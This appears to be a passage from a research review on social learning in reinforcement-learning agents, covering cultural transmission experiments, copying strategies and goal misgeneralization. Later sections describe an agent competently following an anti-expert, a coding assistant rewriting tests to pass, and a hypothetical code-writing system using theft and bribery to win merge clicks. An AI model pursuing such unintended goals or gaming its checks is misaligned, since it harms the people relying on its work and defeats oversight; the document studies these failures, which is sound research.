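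To measure how long the memory lasts, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran ten trials of 900 steps in a row without resetting the world or the agent, with the expert present only in the first. MEDAL-ADR continued to do well for several trials after the expert left, although no training episode had lasted longer than two trials. The agent trained without dropout could not do so for even one trial.

As the games got harder, the agent's memory of the route declined before its ability to follow the bot did. When the bot left after half an episode, the agent remembered the order perfectly in every type of five-sphere game and did well with four spheres. It could still follow perfectly but no longer remembered everything in games with six spheres and a route that crossed itself many times, or in worlds that combined very rough ground with many obstacles. A cycle takes longer in a large or difficult world,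 so the agent sees fewer repetitions and has to remember the order over more steps.

The 2022 version of the work includes a test in which random noise disturbed the expert's movements. Although the agent had never encountered a noisy expert, it could learn the correct route and recall it later with up to 30% noise. At 50%, it could still succeed by following the expert while the expert was present. Above that level, the expert's own behaviour broke down. The noisy experts were still heading for the right spheres, so the test measures tolerance of imprecise movement rather than the ability to recognise a bad teacher, and the agent repeats a wrong route as readily as a correct one.

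These scores do not rule out the possibility that the agent works out the order for itself and behaves differently merely because another player is present. To check this, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test that biologists used on budgerigars in 1965. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions, demonstrates one, and records which one the learner uses. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions around the cycle. An agent that had found the order for itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction, so it would match it about half the time. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction, which is very strong evidence that the information came from the expert. Because the count includes only complete, correct cycles, it does not measure how often the agent succeeded. It also does not show whether the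 agent stores a path or the order of the spheres.

### Neurons that track the expert

Bhoopchand and colleagues also recorded the 512 numbers in the agent's memory over 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers alone whether the expert was present. The classifier learned to put more than 90% of its total weight on a handful of them. The activity of these "social neurons" changed sharply, in size or in sign, when the expert disappeared. An agent trained without the attention loss had no such neurons.

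Another neuron became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of whether the sphere was correct or an expert was nearby. This neuron could help the agent track its place in the cycle.

The researchers replaced the social neurons' values with random ones and measured how well the classifier still worked. This shows where the network holds information about the expert's presence, but not whether the policy relies on it. To find that out, they would have needed to alter the neurons while the agent was acting and see whether it stopped following the expert. The distinction matters because the networks in Multi-Agent Craftax could predict their co-players' movements, but the agents gained nothing from it.

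### From one generation to the next

All of this depends on a bot that already knows the answer, and for harder tasks it may be impossible to write one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested using trained agents as the experts for new agents, generation after generation. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this idea on simpler tasks in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They call the result cultural accumulation and set a demanding standard for it. If each of *G* generations learns for *T* steps, the last generation must do better than a single agent that has learned alone for *G* · *T* steps, because otherwise the succession of generations would have no advantage over training one agent for longer.

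Goal Cycle was unsuitable for testing this, because an agent that has found the cycle has nothing left to discover. Cook and colleagues replaced the cycle with a long sequence that does not repeat, so that each generation could learn a little more of it. In their Goal Sequence, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid has to enter three types of goal in a hidden order and sees only the nine squares in front of it. In Memory Sequence, the agent predicts the next digit of a hidden sequence and does not have to navigate. The third task is a version of the travelling salesperson problem in which the agent has to find a short route through cities whose positions it cannot see.

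A generation can keep what it has learned in its memory or in its network weights. In the *in-context* version, which uses memory, all generations share the same fixed weights. Each one starts with a blank memory and lives for one episode, which consists of several trials in the same world. In the *in-weights* version, each generation is a new network that starts with random weights and lives for a whole training run. Cook and colleagues compare the in-context version to passing on knowledge and the in-weights version to passing on skills.

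The in-context version needs weights that are good at learning from others, so Cook and colleagues first trained a network beside an expert that could see the whole state of the world. They hid the expert more often as an episode went on, so in an episode with four trials it was visible all the time in the first, two thirds of the time in the second, one third in the third and never in the last. They also corrupted some of the expert's information so that it sometimes pursued the wrong target, which gave the learner a reason to explore.

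At test time, this expert was absent. The first generation could watch only an agent with a blank memory, so it had to discover what it could on its own. The best agent of that generation then kept repeating its last trial while new agents with blank memories observed it. The new agents also explored, and the best of them became the demonstrator for the next generation. The in-weights version worked similarly, except that the predecessor gradually disappeared over an entire training run.

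In all three tasks, averaged over ten seeds, in-context generations outperformed agents that had learned alone. In Memory Sequence, they also outperformed the flawed experts they had trained with. In the travelling salesperson task, routes became shorter from one generation to the next. The evidence is weakest for this task because the agents meant to learn alone over a long life made no progress in training, so Cook and colleagues had to compare the generations with agents trained for shorter lives.

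The in-weights results were similar. In Memory Sequence, one handover was enough to beat an agent that had trained alone for five times as long as one generation. In the travelling salesperson task, it took two generations to reach that point, and later generations added little.

Part of the in-weights gain comes from starting each generation with a new network rather than from copying. Networks tend to settle on whatever worked early in training, a problem known as primacy bias, and starting from scratch removes that bias. Cook and colleagues tested this by resetting the last layers of a lone agent's network during training. The resets helped, but combining them with generations worked better than either alone, so learning from predecessors also contributed.

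The selection of demonstrators may also account for some of the gain. The *G* · *T* budget counts only one agent per generation, but each generation contained several (eight in the in-weights travelling salesperson runs). In Goal Sequence, the experimenters showed the next generation only the best agent. In Memory Sequence, learners saw the entire previous generation, which the experimenters had sorted by performance in the in-context version. The in-weights learners had to find out for themselves which agents to copy.

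Unlike the DeepMind agent, these agents learned to use their predecessors without an additional loss. This supports Bhoopchand and colleagues' suggestion that the loss may be unnecessary where the expert is easy to notice. Other agents are easy to notice in Goal Sequence because the grid is tiny and a separate part of the observation marks them.

### Teachers that are too good

Cook and colleagues also varied how often the training expert was right. In Memory Sequence, agents that had trained with a very accurate expert accumulated less over the generations, although better demonstrations normally produce better learners in imitation learning. A learner with a near-perfect expert had little reason to explore during training, so at test time its generation could hardly improve on the one before. Agents whose training expert was too unreliable did badly because they never learned to make use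 of others.

The best level of demonstrator accuracy depends on the task. It was higher in Goal Sequence, probably because learning to find and follow another agent on a grid is already hard when that agent is reliable, but it was still not perfect. Even there, the agents relied somewhat too much on their demonstrators, and their scores usually dipped in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone.

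A chain of learners can also lose what it has gained. In *Language and Experience* (2025), ten generations of simulated players passed on partial knowledge of ten games, and each new player learned from a single teacher. Performance rose over the generations in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, but in two games a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one. One of these is a puzzle in which a single wrong push can block all further progress, so a player may fail despite knowing the rules. Its successor, with no other teacher, then has less to learn from.

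*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) builds on the work of Borsa, Ndousse, Cook and their colleagues, but with language models. It turns fine-tuning into a series of lessons in which the model learns to use feedback given in words.

A behaviour can also spread from machines to people and outlast the machines. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports an experiment with 15 populations in which the first generation included machine players that had found the best strategy for a task. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of the players chose a machine as their demonstrator. By the last generation, every player's chain of demonstrators led back to a machine. In 9 of the 15 populations, people learned the machines' strategy in every later generation. The other six did not sustain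 it throughout, even though their chains also led back to machines, so a chain of demonstrators can continue after the original behaviour is lost.

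## How does an agent tell which co-player is worth copying?

The agent in GoalCycle3D did not have to choose whom to follow, because it met one co-player at a time and that co-player knew the route. In a mixed group, an agent needs some way to tell skilled co-players from unskilled ones. The simplest is a success cue. In Goal Cycle, the grid task in which novices learned to follow experts, every agent's colour changes with the reward it has recently collected.

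### A colour that tracks reward

Ndousse and colleagues calculate the colour from a running total, *c*, of each agent's rewards. If the reward *r* at a step is zero or positive, the new total is

*c*ₜ = α · *c*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ

and if the agent incurs a penalty, the total goes back to 0. The constant α is slightly below 1, so old rewards gradually lose their weight. The share of blue in the agent's colour is 1/(1 + e^(−*c*)), which rises from one half towards 1 as the total grows. The rest of the colour is red.

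The appendix gives α as 0.99. With that value and a starting total of 0, a short run might go like this:

| Steps | What happens | Total *c* | Share of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | First tile, +1 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2–11 | No reward | falls to 0.90 | 71% |
| 12 | Correct tile, +1 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 13–22 | No reward | falls to 1.71 | 85% |
| 23 | Wrong tile, −1.5 | 0 | 50% |

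The last row conflicts with the main text, which says an agent turns red after a penalty. Under the printed formula, the total never drops below 0, so no agent can be redder than an even mix. Ndousse's notes on the environment, *Goal cycle environments*, match the main text in saying that agents start red, become bluer with each reward and go back to red after a penalty. The documentation for EnvPool's *MarlGrid*, a reimplementation that uses the original code as its reference, also matches the main text. The printed formula therefore probably omits a step that turns a total of 0 into pure red. EnvPool also uses a default α of 0.95, so a reward loses half its weight in about 14 steps, compared with 69 steps at 0.99. The exact colours that novices saw are uncertain, but blue means recent reward in every version.

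The cue separates experts from beginners better than it ranks experts. Over a long episode, an agent that earns a point every 10 steps and one that earns a point every 20 steps both become almost completely blue. The cue can also be at its lowest when an expert is most worth watching. An expert that enters a wrong tile rules out one of the two possible cycles, so it learns the correct order at the moment its colour resets. A novice with a memory could learn to allow for this, but Ndousse and colleagues did not examine whether theirs did.

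Ndousse and colleagues also report no run without the colours, so it is unknown how much the cue contributed. In one test, they added two agents that moved at random to a maze that also contained experts. The social learners still did better than the comparison agents. This shows some ability to ignore unhelpful co-players, although a random walker is easy to recognise from its movements alone. They acknowledge that they assumed a visible cue, and they leave the question of how to judge a co-player's performance without one to later research.

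In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (2020), 225 people answered quiz questions and could copy one another. Those who copied more scored higher when they could see how successful or how popular the others were, but the evidence for a benefit was weak without that information. This difference is only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and the two estimates overlap. Most people also copied very little, and 68 never did.

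*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) found that entrants often copied the current leader. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 on an index of similarity to the leader's code. Only 26% were that similar to code submitted after the leader's, so entrants were copying the best entry and not just the latest one.

### Why copying can pay without a careful choice

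Copying can be worthwhile even for a learner that chooses badly whom to copy, because the others have already discarded much of what did not work. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) demonstrated this with a computer tournament that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and received 104 entries.

Each simulated agent could use any of 100 behaviours, once it had learned them. The payoffs differed and changed from time to time. In each round, the agent made one of three moves:

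- *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not know.
- *Observe* revealed, with some error, a behaviour that another agent was using and what it paid.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour that the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. Agents could not identify one another, so they could not single out a successful individual and follow it.

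The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together under a range of conditions. The winner, discountmachine, relied almost entirely on Observe when it learned, and so did the runner-up, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote discountmachine to learn only through Innovate, it came last. Observe had no built-in advantage, since both moves took one round. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

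Observing worked well because agents that exploited used the best behaviour they knew, so observers copied behaviours that were better on average than the random ones found by innovating. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, in which the best of *k* random draws is on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the mean. The better of two behaviours is therefore worth 1.5 times the mean, and the best of five about 2.3 times. Copying did poorly in modified simulations that removed this selection, but with it, strategies that relied on copying did well even when Observe gave no information about payoffs.

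Discountmachine was also careful about old information. If an agent learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, and it estimates that payoffs change with probability *p* per round, the expected payoff now is

*w* · (1 − *p*)^*i* + *m* · (1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)

where *m* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 five rounds ago, the average is 4 and *p* is 0.1. The chance that the payoff is still the same is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the behaviour is now worth about 7.5. The runner-up used the same expression, but only discountmachine went further and discounted copied information more heavily in worlds that changed quickly. A success cue ages in the same way, which is a reason for it to fade as the colours in Goal Cycle do.

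The strategies that did best in the tournament generally produced the lowest average payoffs when every agent in a population used the same one. They relied on other agents to find new behaviours, or on copying errors that introduced new behaviours by accident. Economists have derived a similar free-rider problem for rational agents that can observe one another's results, although *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) describes the evidence from experiments with people as mixed.

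The filter helps the copier only if the demonstrator's best behaviour is also good for the copier. This was always true in the tournament, because each behaviour gave the same reward to every agent that used it.

### Which rules a network finds for itself

Rendell and colleagues compared strategies that people had written, whereas Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to find one. In their simulations, 100 agents each hold a solution, which is a string of 15 zeros and ones. The payoff of each digit depends on several others, so there are many good but imperfect solutions, and an agent that changes one digit at a time can easily get stuck on one of them. At every step, each agent sees the solutions and payoffs of three others chosen at random, along with their rank and how common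 each solution is. The network starts with no built-in interpretation of these numbers. It outputs the probability of a one for each digit of the agent's next solution.

All the agents use the same network, but each gets its own payoff as its reward. The payoffs change at the start of every training round, so the network cannot memorise one good solution. It went through four stages:

1. At first it ignored the others and searched at random.
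2. After about 1,500 rounds, it copied whichever solution was most common.
3. By about 2,500 rounds, it copied the solution with the highest payoff.
4. After 3,000 rounds, it began to compare the best payoff it saw with its own. If the other agent was doing better, it copied. Otherwise, it searched at random.

The final network achieved an average payoff of 83.03. The best of twelve standard rules, which works much like stage 4, achieved 77.54. Conformity came first partly because Ha and Jeong gave the network the frequency of each solution as a ready-made number. Learning took longer when they left that number out. Leaving out the payoff ranking delayed the final stage even more, which suggests that how easily an agent can read a cue affects whether it learns to use it.

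The network also learned how accurately to copy. In the standard setting, it reproduced each digit of the better solution with a probability of about 96%. If this holds independently for all 15 digits, about half the copies contain at least one change, which may be an improvement. The probability was 99% when the payoffs changed every 50 steps and 93% in a smoother landscape with more time. Each of these last two networks did worse in the other's environment than the network trained there. In the smoother landscape, the best standard rule was based on conformity, but the network still learned to copy successful agents and outperformed that rule.

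Ha and Jeong interpret the random search in stage 4 as long-term cooperation, because an agent that searches at random rarely improves its own position but gives others new solutions to copy. The shared network complicates this interpretation, because any change to it alters the behaviour of all 100 agents at once, so no agent can stop searching while the rest continue. Agents with separate networks could stop individually, and might settle into the free-riding that Rendell and colleagues observed.

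*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) proposes that in people, too, a general ability to learn from reward can explain rules such as "copy the majority" and "copy successful others", which researchers usually treat as separate and specialised. Ha and Jeong's result supports the idea that learning from reward is enough under favourable conditions, where agents see exact payoffs and any solution that is good for one agent is equally good for all.

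### Simple cues without an inferred goal

In many environments, a learner can see what a co-player does but not what it earns. The learner can then follow a simple rule, such as staying near an expert, or try to infer the expert's goal. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* tested two simple rules in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. An expert was present for the first ten episodes and absent for the next ten.

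The first rule, *decision biasing*, mixes two policies:

π = (1 − ω) · π_own + ω · π_social

The social policy always moves towards the place where the learner last saw the expert, and ω sets how much influence this policy has. The second rule, *value shaping*, adds a fixed bonus to the learner's estimate of an action's value whenever the learner sees the expert take that action. The study gave each rule to model-free learners, which only estimate the value of each action in each place, and to model-based learners, which also build a map of how places connect and use it to rehearse moves they have made before.

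While the expert was present, every learner that used either rule did better than the best learner that used neither, and value shaping brought learners up to the expert's level. After the expert left, value shaping continued to work for both model-free and model-based learners. Model-free learners that used decision biasing did much worse than before, falling below similar learners that had never had an expert, because they had learned little about places the expert did not go. Model-based learners that used decision biasing kept improving and eventually did best of all, because they could use their maps to plan new routes.

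Neither rule requires the learner to know why the expert acts as it does, yet in most cases the learners' value estimates came to resemble the expert's. The study did not include a learner that infers goals, so it cannot show how much inference would have added. The expert also sought the same rewards as the learner. This matters because the value-shaping bonus is the same whether the expert's action leads to 75 points or to none, so the rule works only if the expert's choices are good for the learner. In a second experiment, two of the rewards switched places after the expert left. Nearly all learners performed worse at first, including those whose bonuses now favored the wrong site, but the model-based learners recovered.

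### When a co-player's rewards differ from the learner's

How strongly a co-player's success suggests that an option is good for the learner depends on the correlation, *r*, between their rewards. Suppose there are many options, each giving the learner and the co-player different rewards. If each agent's rewards are measured in standard deviations from that agent's average, and the two agents' rewards follow a joint normal distribution, an option that gives the co-player *x* will give the learner *r* · *x* on average. When the co-player gets 2, the learner can expect 1.6 if *r* is 0.8, 0 (the average) if *r* is 0, and −1 if *r* is −0.5.

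Now suppose that each co-player is using a different option at random, and the learner copies the one that earns the most. The table shows the learner's average payoff:

| Correlation *r* | Best of 10 co-players | Best of 100 co-players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.25 |

Choosing from a larger group helps the learner if *r* is positive and hurts it if *r* is negative. A learner that copied a co-player at random would get 0 on average in every row, so when rewards conflict, copying a successful co-player is worse than copying a random one.

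A learner can still use a negative correlation if it knows about it, which is why Borsa and colleagues' learner could profit from choosing the opposite fruit to its teacher. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* uses the same logic in an experiment with people. If learners have reliable information that the demonstrators were playing a different game, the best choice is to copy the minority. But it is hard to find out what *r* is. A learner that has to estimate it from its own results would need more than 40 pairs of payoffs before a correlation of 0.3 stood out clearly from chance.

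People seem able to handle intermediate cases. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) report in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* that people still learn from others whose rewards differ from their own. In the example above, it makes sense to give such a person's success less weight, in proportion to *r*, rather than ignore it.

### Separating what others want from what they know

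A single correlation treats everything a co-player does as equally relevant. A driver on the way to a different destination still shows where the road is blocked. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, developed a method that lets a learner use this kind of knowledge without adopting the other agent's goal. It assumes that every agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same features of the world:

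*R*(*s*, *a*) = Φ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Here Φ lists the features that result from action *a* in state *s*, and is the same for all agents. The weights *w* represent how much a particular agent values each feature. Ψ is the discounted sum of features that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then follows its usual policy. The value of the action to that agent is Ψ · *w*.

For example, suppose the features are wood and water. One co-player's policy leads to 4 units of wood and 1 of water, and another's leads to 1 unit of wood and 3 of water. The first co-player wants only wood, so it does very well by its own standards, with a value of 4. For a learner that wants only water, the first policy is worth 1 and the second is worth 3. If each unit of wood also lowers the learner's value by 1, the first policy is worth −3 and the second is worth 2. A learner that judges co-players only by their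 success might copy the first, but one that evaluates both policies with its own weights chooses the second.

The learner has to estimate all these quantities from behaviour. The method first finds values of Ψ and *w* for each co-player that make its observed actions likely. It then adjusts the features Φ to be consistent with them, since Φ at one step must equal Ψ at that step minus the discounted Ψ at the next. The learner infers its own weights from its own rewards. At each step, it uses these weights to evaluate what would follow from its own policy and from each co-player's, and takes the action with the highest value.

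Filos and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation learning in grid worlds, a traffic simulator and a video game task. They also report that it falls back on ordinary reinforcement learning when the demonstrations are useless or misleading. This would make it a good response to co-players with other goals, but the learner must know each co-player's identity and actions, which is more information than the novices in Goal Cycle had. The method also treats every co-player as nearly optimal for some goal, so if one keeps making the same mistake, the learner infers that it wants the result. Goals may also change during an episode, as they do in *ColorGrid* (2025), an environment for testing goal inference, so the learner's estimate of what a co-player wants may be out of date.

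### Luck and hidden costs

Success can also mislead a learner that has exactly the same reward as its co-player. Suppose each co-player's score is its true payoff plus luck, and the two vary equally across co-players. A co-player that scores 2 above the average then has an expected true payoff only 1 above the average. If the learner's reward also differs from the co-player's, with an *r* of 0.8, the learner can expect to gain only 0.8. Even among ten equally good co-players, the top scorer will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

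Observing each co-player several times reduces the problem. With four independent scores per co-player, the average is much closer to the true payoff, and 80% of any lead reflects a real difference. A cue that covers a longer history, such as the colour in Goal Cycle at an α of 0.99, therefore filters out more luck, but it takes longer to show that a once successful agent is now failing. A learner can also be less likely to switch when the difference in scores is small, as in the proportional rule.

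Observing a co-player for longer does not help with damage that the cue leaves out. A delivery robot that takes a rough shortcut may have the best delivery times for months while it wears out its wheels. If the cue measures only delivery times, a learner that copies the robot will wear out its wheels too. If the shortcut gains 2 points and causes 3 points of damage, a learner with the same reward rule would expect to gain 2 points but would lose 1. If the damage falls on someone else, the learner's own reward never corrects the mistake. When high scores come from the shortcut, the top-ranked agents are the most likely to be taking it.

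## What happens when the co-player is wrong or has another goal?

A co-player can be a bad example in several ways. It may share the learner's reward but be right only most of the time. It may attempt the same task and get every step wrong. Or it may play very well for a reward that the learner doesn't receive. In a small test, learners still gained something from experts of limited skill. Consistent error did far more damage, because DeepMind's sphere agent kept following a wrong guide while it lost points. There is less direct evidence about conflicting rewards, but we can work out what a follower would lose from the sphere task's scoring rules.

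### A less skilled co-player

In most runs of Goal Cycle, novices learned beside experts that played almost perfectly. Ndousse and colleagues also trained five novices beside weaker experts, whose weights they froze so that the experts could not improve. These novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they ended with lower scores than novices that had strong experts. Only one of the five surpassed its experts.

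The lone agents were easy to beat because they stopped after the first tile and earned only one point. The comparison between strong and weak experts is uncertain. Even if four of five novices surpassed their strong experts, according to one figure caption, a gap at least as wide as four against one would occur by chance about one time in five.

A short calculation shows why a mediocre guide can be worth following. Suppose a co-player enters the correct tile with probability *p*, and the novice follows it into every tile. A correct tile earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5, so each tile brings the novice

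*p* − 1.5 · (1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 1.5

points on average. This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.6. A guide that is right 80% of the time is worth half a point per tile, compared with a full point for a perfect guide. In DeepMind's world of spheres, where a mistake loses only 1 point, following pays as long as the guide is right more than half the time. A novice that hangs back, as successful ones in Goal Cycle did, can do better still.

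### A co-player that is always wrong

The DeepMind agent had trained only with bots that visited the spheres in the correct order. Bhoopchand and colleagues then let it watch a bot that took a wrong order for half an episode and disappeared. The agent followed the bot and continued on the same wrong route after the bot had gone.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a variation in which the bot showed the correct route for 900 steps, then switched to a wrong one while still in view. The agent followed it onto the wrong route. In another episode, the bot left after the correct first half, and the agent continued correctly from memory. The agent had therefore probably remembered the correct route in the first episode too, but abandoned it to follow the bot. Each result is a plot of a single episode, so the plots show that this behaviour can occur but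 not how often it does.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same agent in worlds 32 metres across, with obstacles, five spheres and a partner bot that stayed throughout. The agent played 100 runs with each of three partners: the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, and an anti-expert that always went to an incorrect next sphere. The agent kept following its partner, and with the anti-expert it scored far worse than a random policy.

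The scoring rules explain how following can be so much worse than acting at random. Suppose the correct order is 1-2-3-4-5 and then back to 1. Moving between neighbours in this order earns a point, and any other move to a new sphere loses one. The anti-expert can take the order 1-3-5-2-4, which never moves between neighbours:

| Visit | Sphere | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
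| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | −9 |

The first sphere always earns a point, so after *n* visits a follower has 2 − *n* points. After eleven visits, or two full laps, it has −9, while an agent that followed a real expert would have 11. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing or acts randomly usually ends with 0 or 1. The navigation skill that makes the follower good at its task also lets it lose points quickly.

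The agent had the information it needed to notice the problem, because it observes its most recent reward. Shah and colleagues would have liked it to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, lose a point at the second, and then start looking for the correct order itself. In a blog post, DeepMind (2022) also stresses that the agent followed the anti-expert even though it could observe its negative reward.

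With five spheres, a learner that recognised an anti-expert could use it to work out the correct cycle. There are ten pairs of spheres, and a full lap by the anti-expert uses five of them, all wrong, so the other five are the steps of the correct cycle. Borsa and colleagues' learner had learned a simpler reversal, which was to head for the opposite fruit to its teacher.

### Why the lost points did not help

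During training, the DeepMind agent lost points because it had strayed into the wrong sphere or forgotten the order, never because the bot was wrong, so a good response was to return to the bot's route. Losing points should have warned the agent about an anti-expert, but in training it had been, if anything, a reason to follow the bot more closely.

A learner that applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would never suspect a bad bot if no training bot was ever wrong. Suppose that an agent following a good bot still loses a point on 5% of its visits through its own mistakes, and that an agent following an anti-expert loses one on every visit after the first. If one training bot in 100 had been an anti-expert, the learner would put the probability of a bad bot at 17% after one lost point, 80% after two in a row and 99% after three. If none had been,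 the probability would start at zero and stay there, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence gives zero.

The network does not carry out this calculation explicitly. Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that this kind of training builds approximately Bayes-optimal copying into the weights. That copying is optimal relative to the situations that occurred in training. They call the failure unsurprising because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts, and they suggest training with more varied ones.

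### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues use the anti-expert as their main example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This differs from specification gaming, where a system exploits a faulty reward, as the coding assistant did when it rewrote the tests. The reward in the sphere task was correct because the agent earned points only for entering the right spheres, never for being near the bot.

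A correct reward may not distinguish between two goals. In training, an agent that visited the spheres in the correct order and an agent that imitated the bot would have behaved the same way and earned the same points. More generally, two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training but behave differently in a new situation. The training score doesn't determine which one emerges. That depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that a given network and algorithm tend to find.

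Shah and colleagues build their definition from two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. They call this provisional. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without any further tuning, it amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions, all of which apply in the new setting:

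1. The model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The agent clearly meets the second condition, since it scored far below what it would have earned by standing still.

The evidence for the third is also good. An agent that had broken down could not reach a very negative score, because it has to keep finding spheres to lose points. With the anti-expert, the agent still found its way around obstacles. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they turned the agent's observations upside down. In that test, the agent got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which they class as a failure of capability.

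The other goal is harder to describe. DeepMind calls it following the red agent, after the bot's colour in an illustration, while Shah and colleagues list it as imitating the demonstration. Imitation fits better because the agent repeated a wrong route even when there was nobody left to follow.

The first condition is the hardest to establish. The fully trained agent cannot solve its task unless a bot is there at the beginning, so it may not know how to find an order by experiment, as it would have to beside an anti-expert. Shah and colleagues list moving around and imitating as the agent's relevant capabilities, but they do not report trying to tune it to succeed beside an anti-expert. If quick tuning did not work, the agent's failure there would be a failure of capability by their definition. Tuning might work, because a version of the agent that trained in a small, empty world did learn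 to experiment.

The episode in which the bot went wrong halfway largely avoids this problem. The agent had already visited the spheres in the correct order, so it didn't need to discover the order and could probably have continued from memory, as it did when the bot disappeared. That makes the episode a cleaner example of the definition than the anti-expert test, although it is only one episode and the anti-expert test had 100 runs.

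### A goal or a sound habit?

A sceptic could object that "goal" is too strong a word. An agent that has met only reliable guides has learned the sensible habit of copying the guide, which worked in every situation it trained for. When researchers then introduce a guide that is wrong on purpose, the habit fails, as almost any habit would under some conditions. We can explain that failure without supposing that the agent has acquired an aim of its own.

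Shah and colleagues reply that their definition applies to behaviour, so a model can satisfy it without any internal representation of a goal or any desire to pursue it. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as if it had goals because this helps predict what it will do. The definition also doesn't require the model to search through possible plans, and they say this distinguishes it from mesa-optimisation, an earlier concept for learned models that search with an explicit objective.

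*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "goal" more strictly, only for behaviour that is directed at an outcome. In its best-known example, an agent trained on a video game with a coin always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully made its way to the wrong place. To decide whether a policy is goal-directed, the paper uses a framework that compares two explanations of a behaviour: that the system is pursuing a goal, or that it is a device that turns inputs into outputs. This is close to the sceptic's distinction. Under this usage, the sphere agent would need to pass a further test before anyone could say that it had the wrong goal.

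The strength of the objection depends on what the training contained. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid collects apples, which earn a point each, and avoids monsters, which take a point away. It can also collect shields, which protect it from monsters but earn no points themselves. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after destroying the monsters, and so gathered fewer apples. Their training rewarded apples but not shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The sphere agent's training included no bad guides, so it is harder to fault that agent for not learning to recognise one.

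The objection and the reply are compatible, but they affect which conclusions the example supports. One conclusion it supports is that an agent that stays competent can do more damage than one that breaks down. This holds whether the agent has a goal or a habit, because the follower loses 9 points in eleven visits either way.

Shah and colleagues also conclude more broadly that powerful systems might pursue unintended goals with catastrophic results. In one of their hypothetical stories, a programming system has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its code instead of the goal of writing useful code. As it becomes more capable, it finds that theft and bribery get it more clicks. This requires the system to find new ways to reach its goal when the old ones are no longer the best. The sphere agent shows a little of this flexibility when it gets around unfamiliar obstacles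 to stay on the bot's route. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would find a very different way to keep imitating if the usual way stopped working, or that it would resist correction.

Researchers could learn more about what drives the sphere agent by adapting an experiment on the coin game. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent scored almost the same, so it had only been collecting coins it ran into on its way to the end of the level. For the sphere agent, researchers would remove the reward reading from its observations while it was with an anti-expert. If its behaviour stayed the same, the agent had been ignoring its losses. If it followed the anti-expert even more closely, the losses had been having some effect, but too little to make it stop following.

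The sphere agent is also unusual among these examples because its developers did not set out to produce the failure. Edward Hughes, who helped build the agent, told Shah and colleagues about the case. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion on the online Alignment Forum, one of the researchers writes that the failure took "no coaxing at all", though someone did have to build an anti-expert to expose it. Most of their other examples were constructed deliberately, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

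### A co-player with another reward

In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues suggested future work on experts whose goals differ from the novices'. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training the agent with such experts, but their own bots all had access to the order the learner had to follow.

The anti-expert test covers one extreme case of a co-player with another goal. A skilled co-player whose reward was the reverse of the learner's, with a point for every wrong sphere, could take the same route as the anti-expert. The learner sees only the route, so it would lose the same amount whether the co-player was mistaken or was playing well for the opposite reward.

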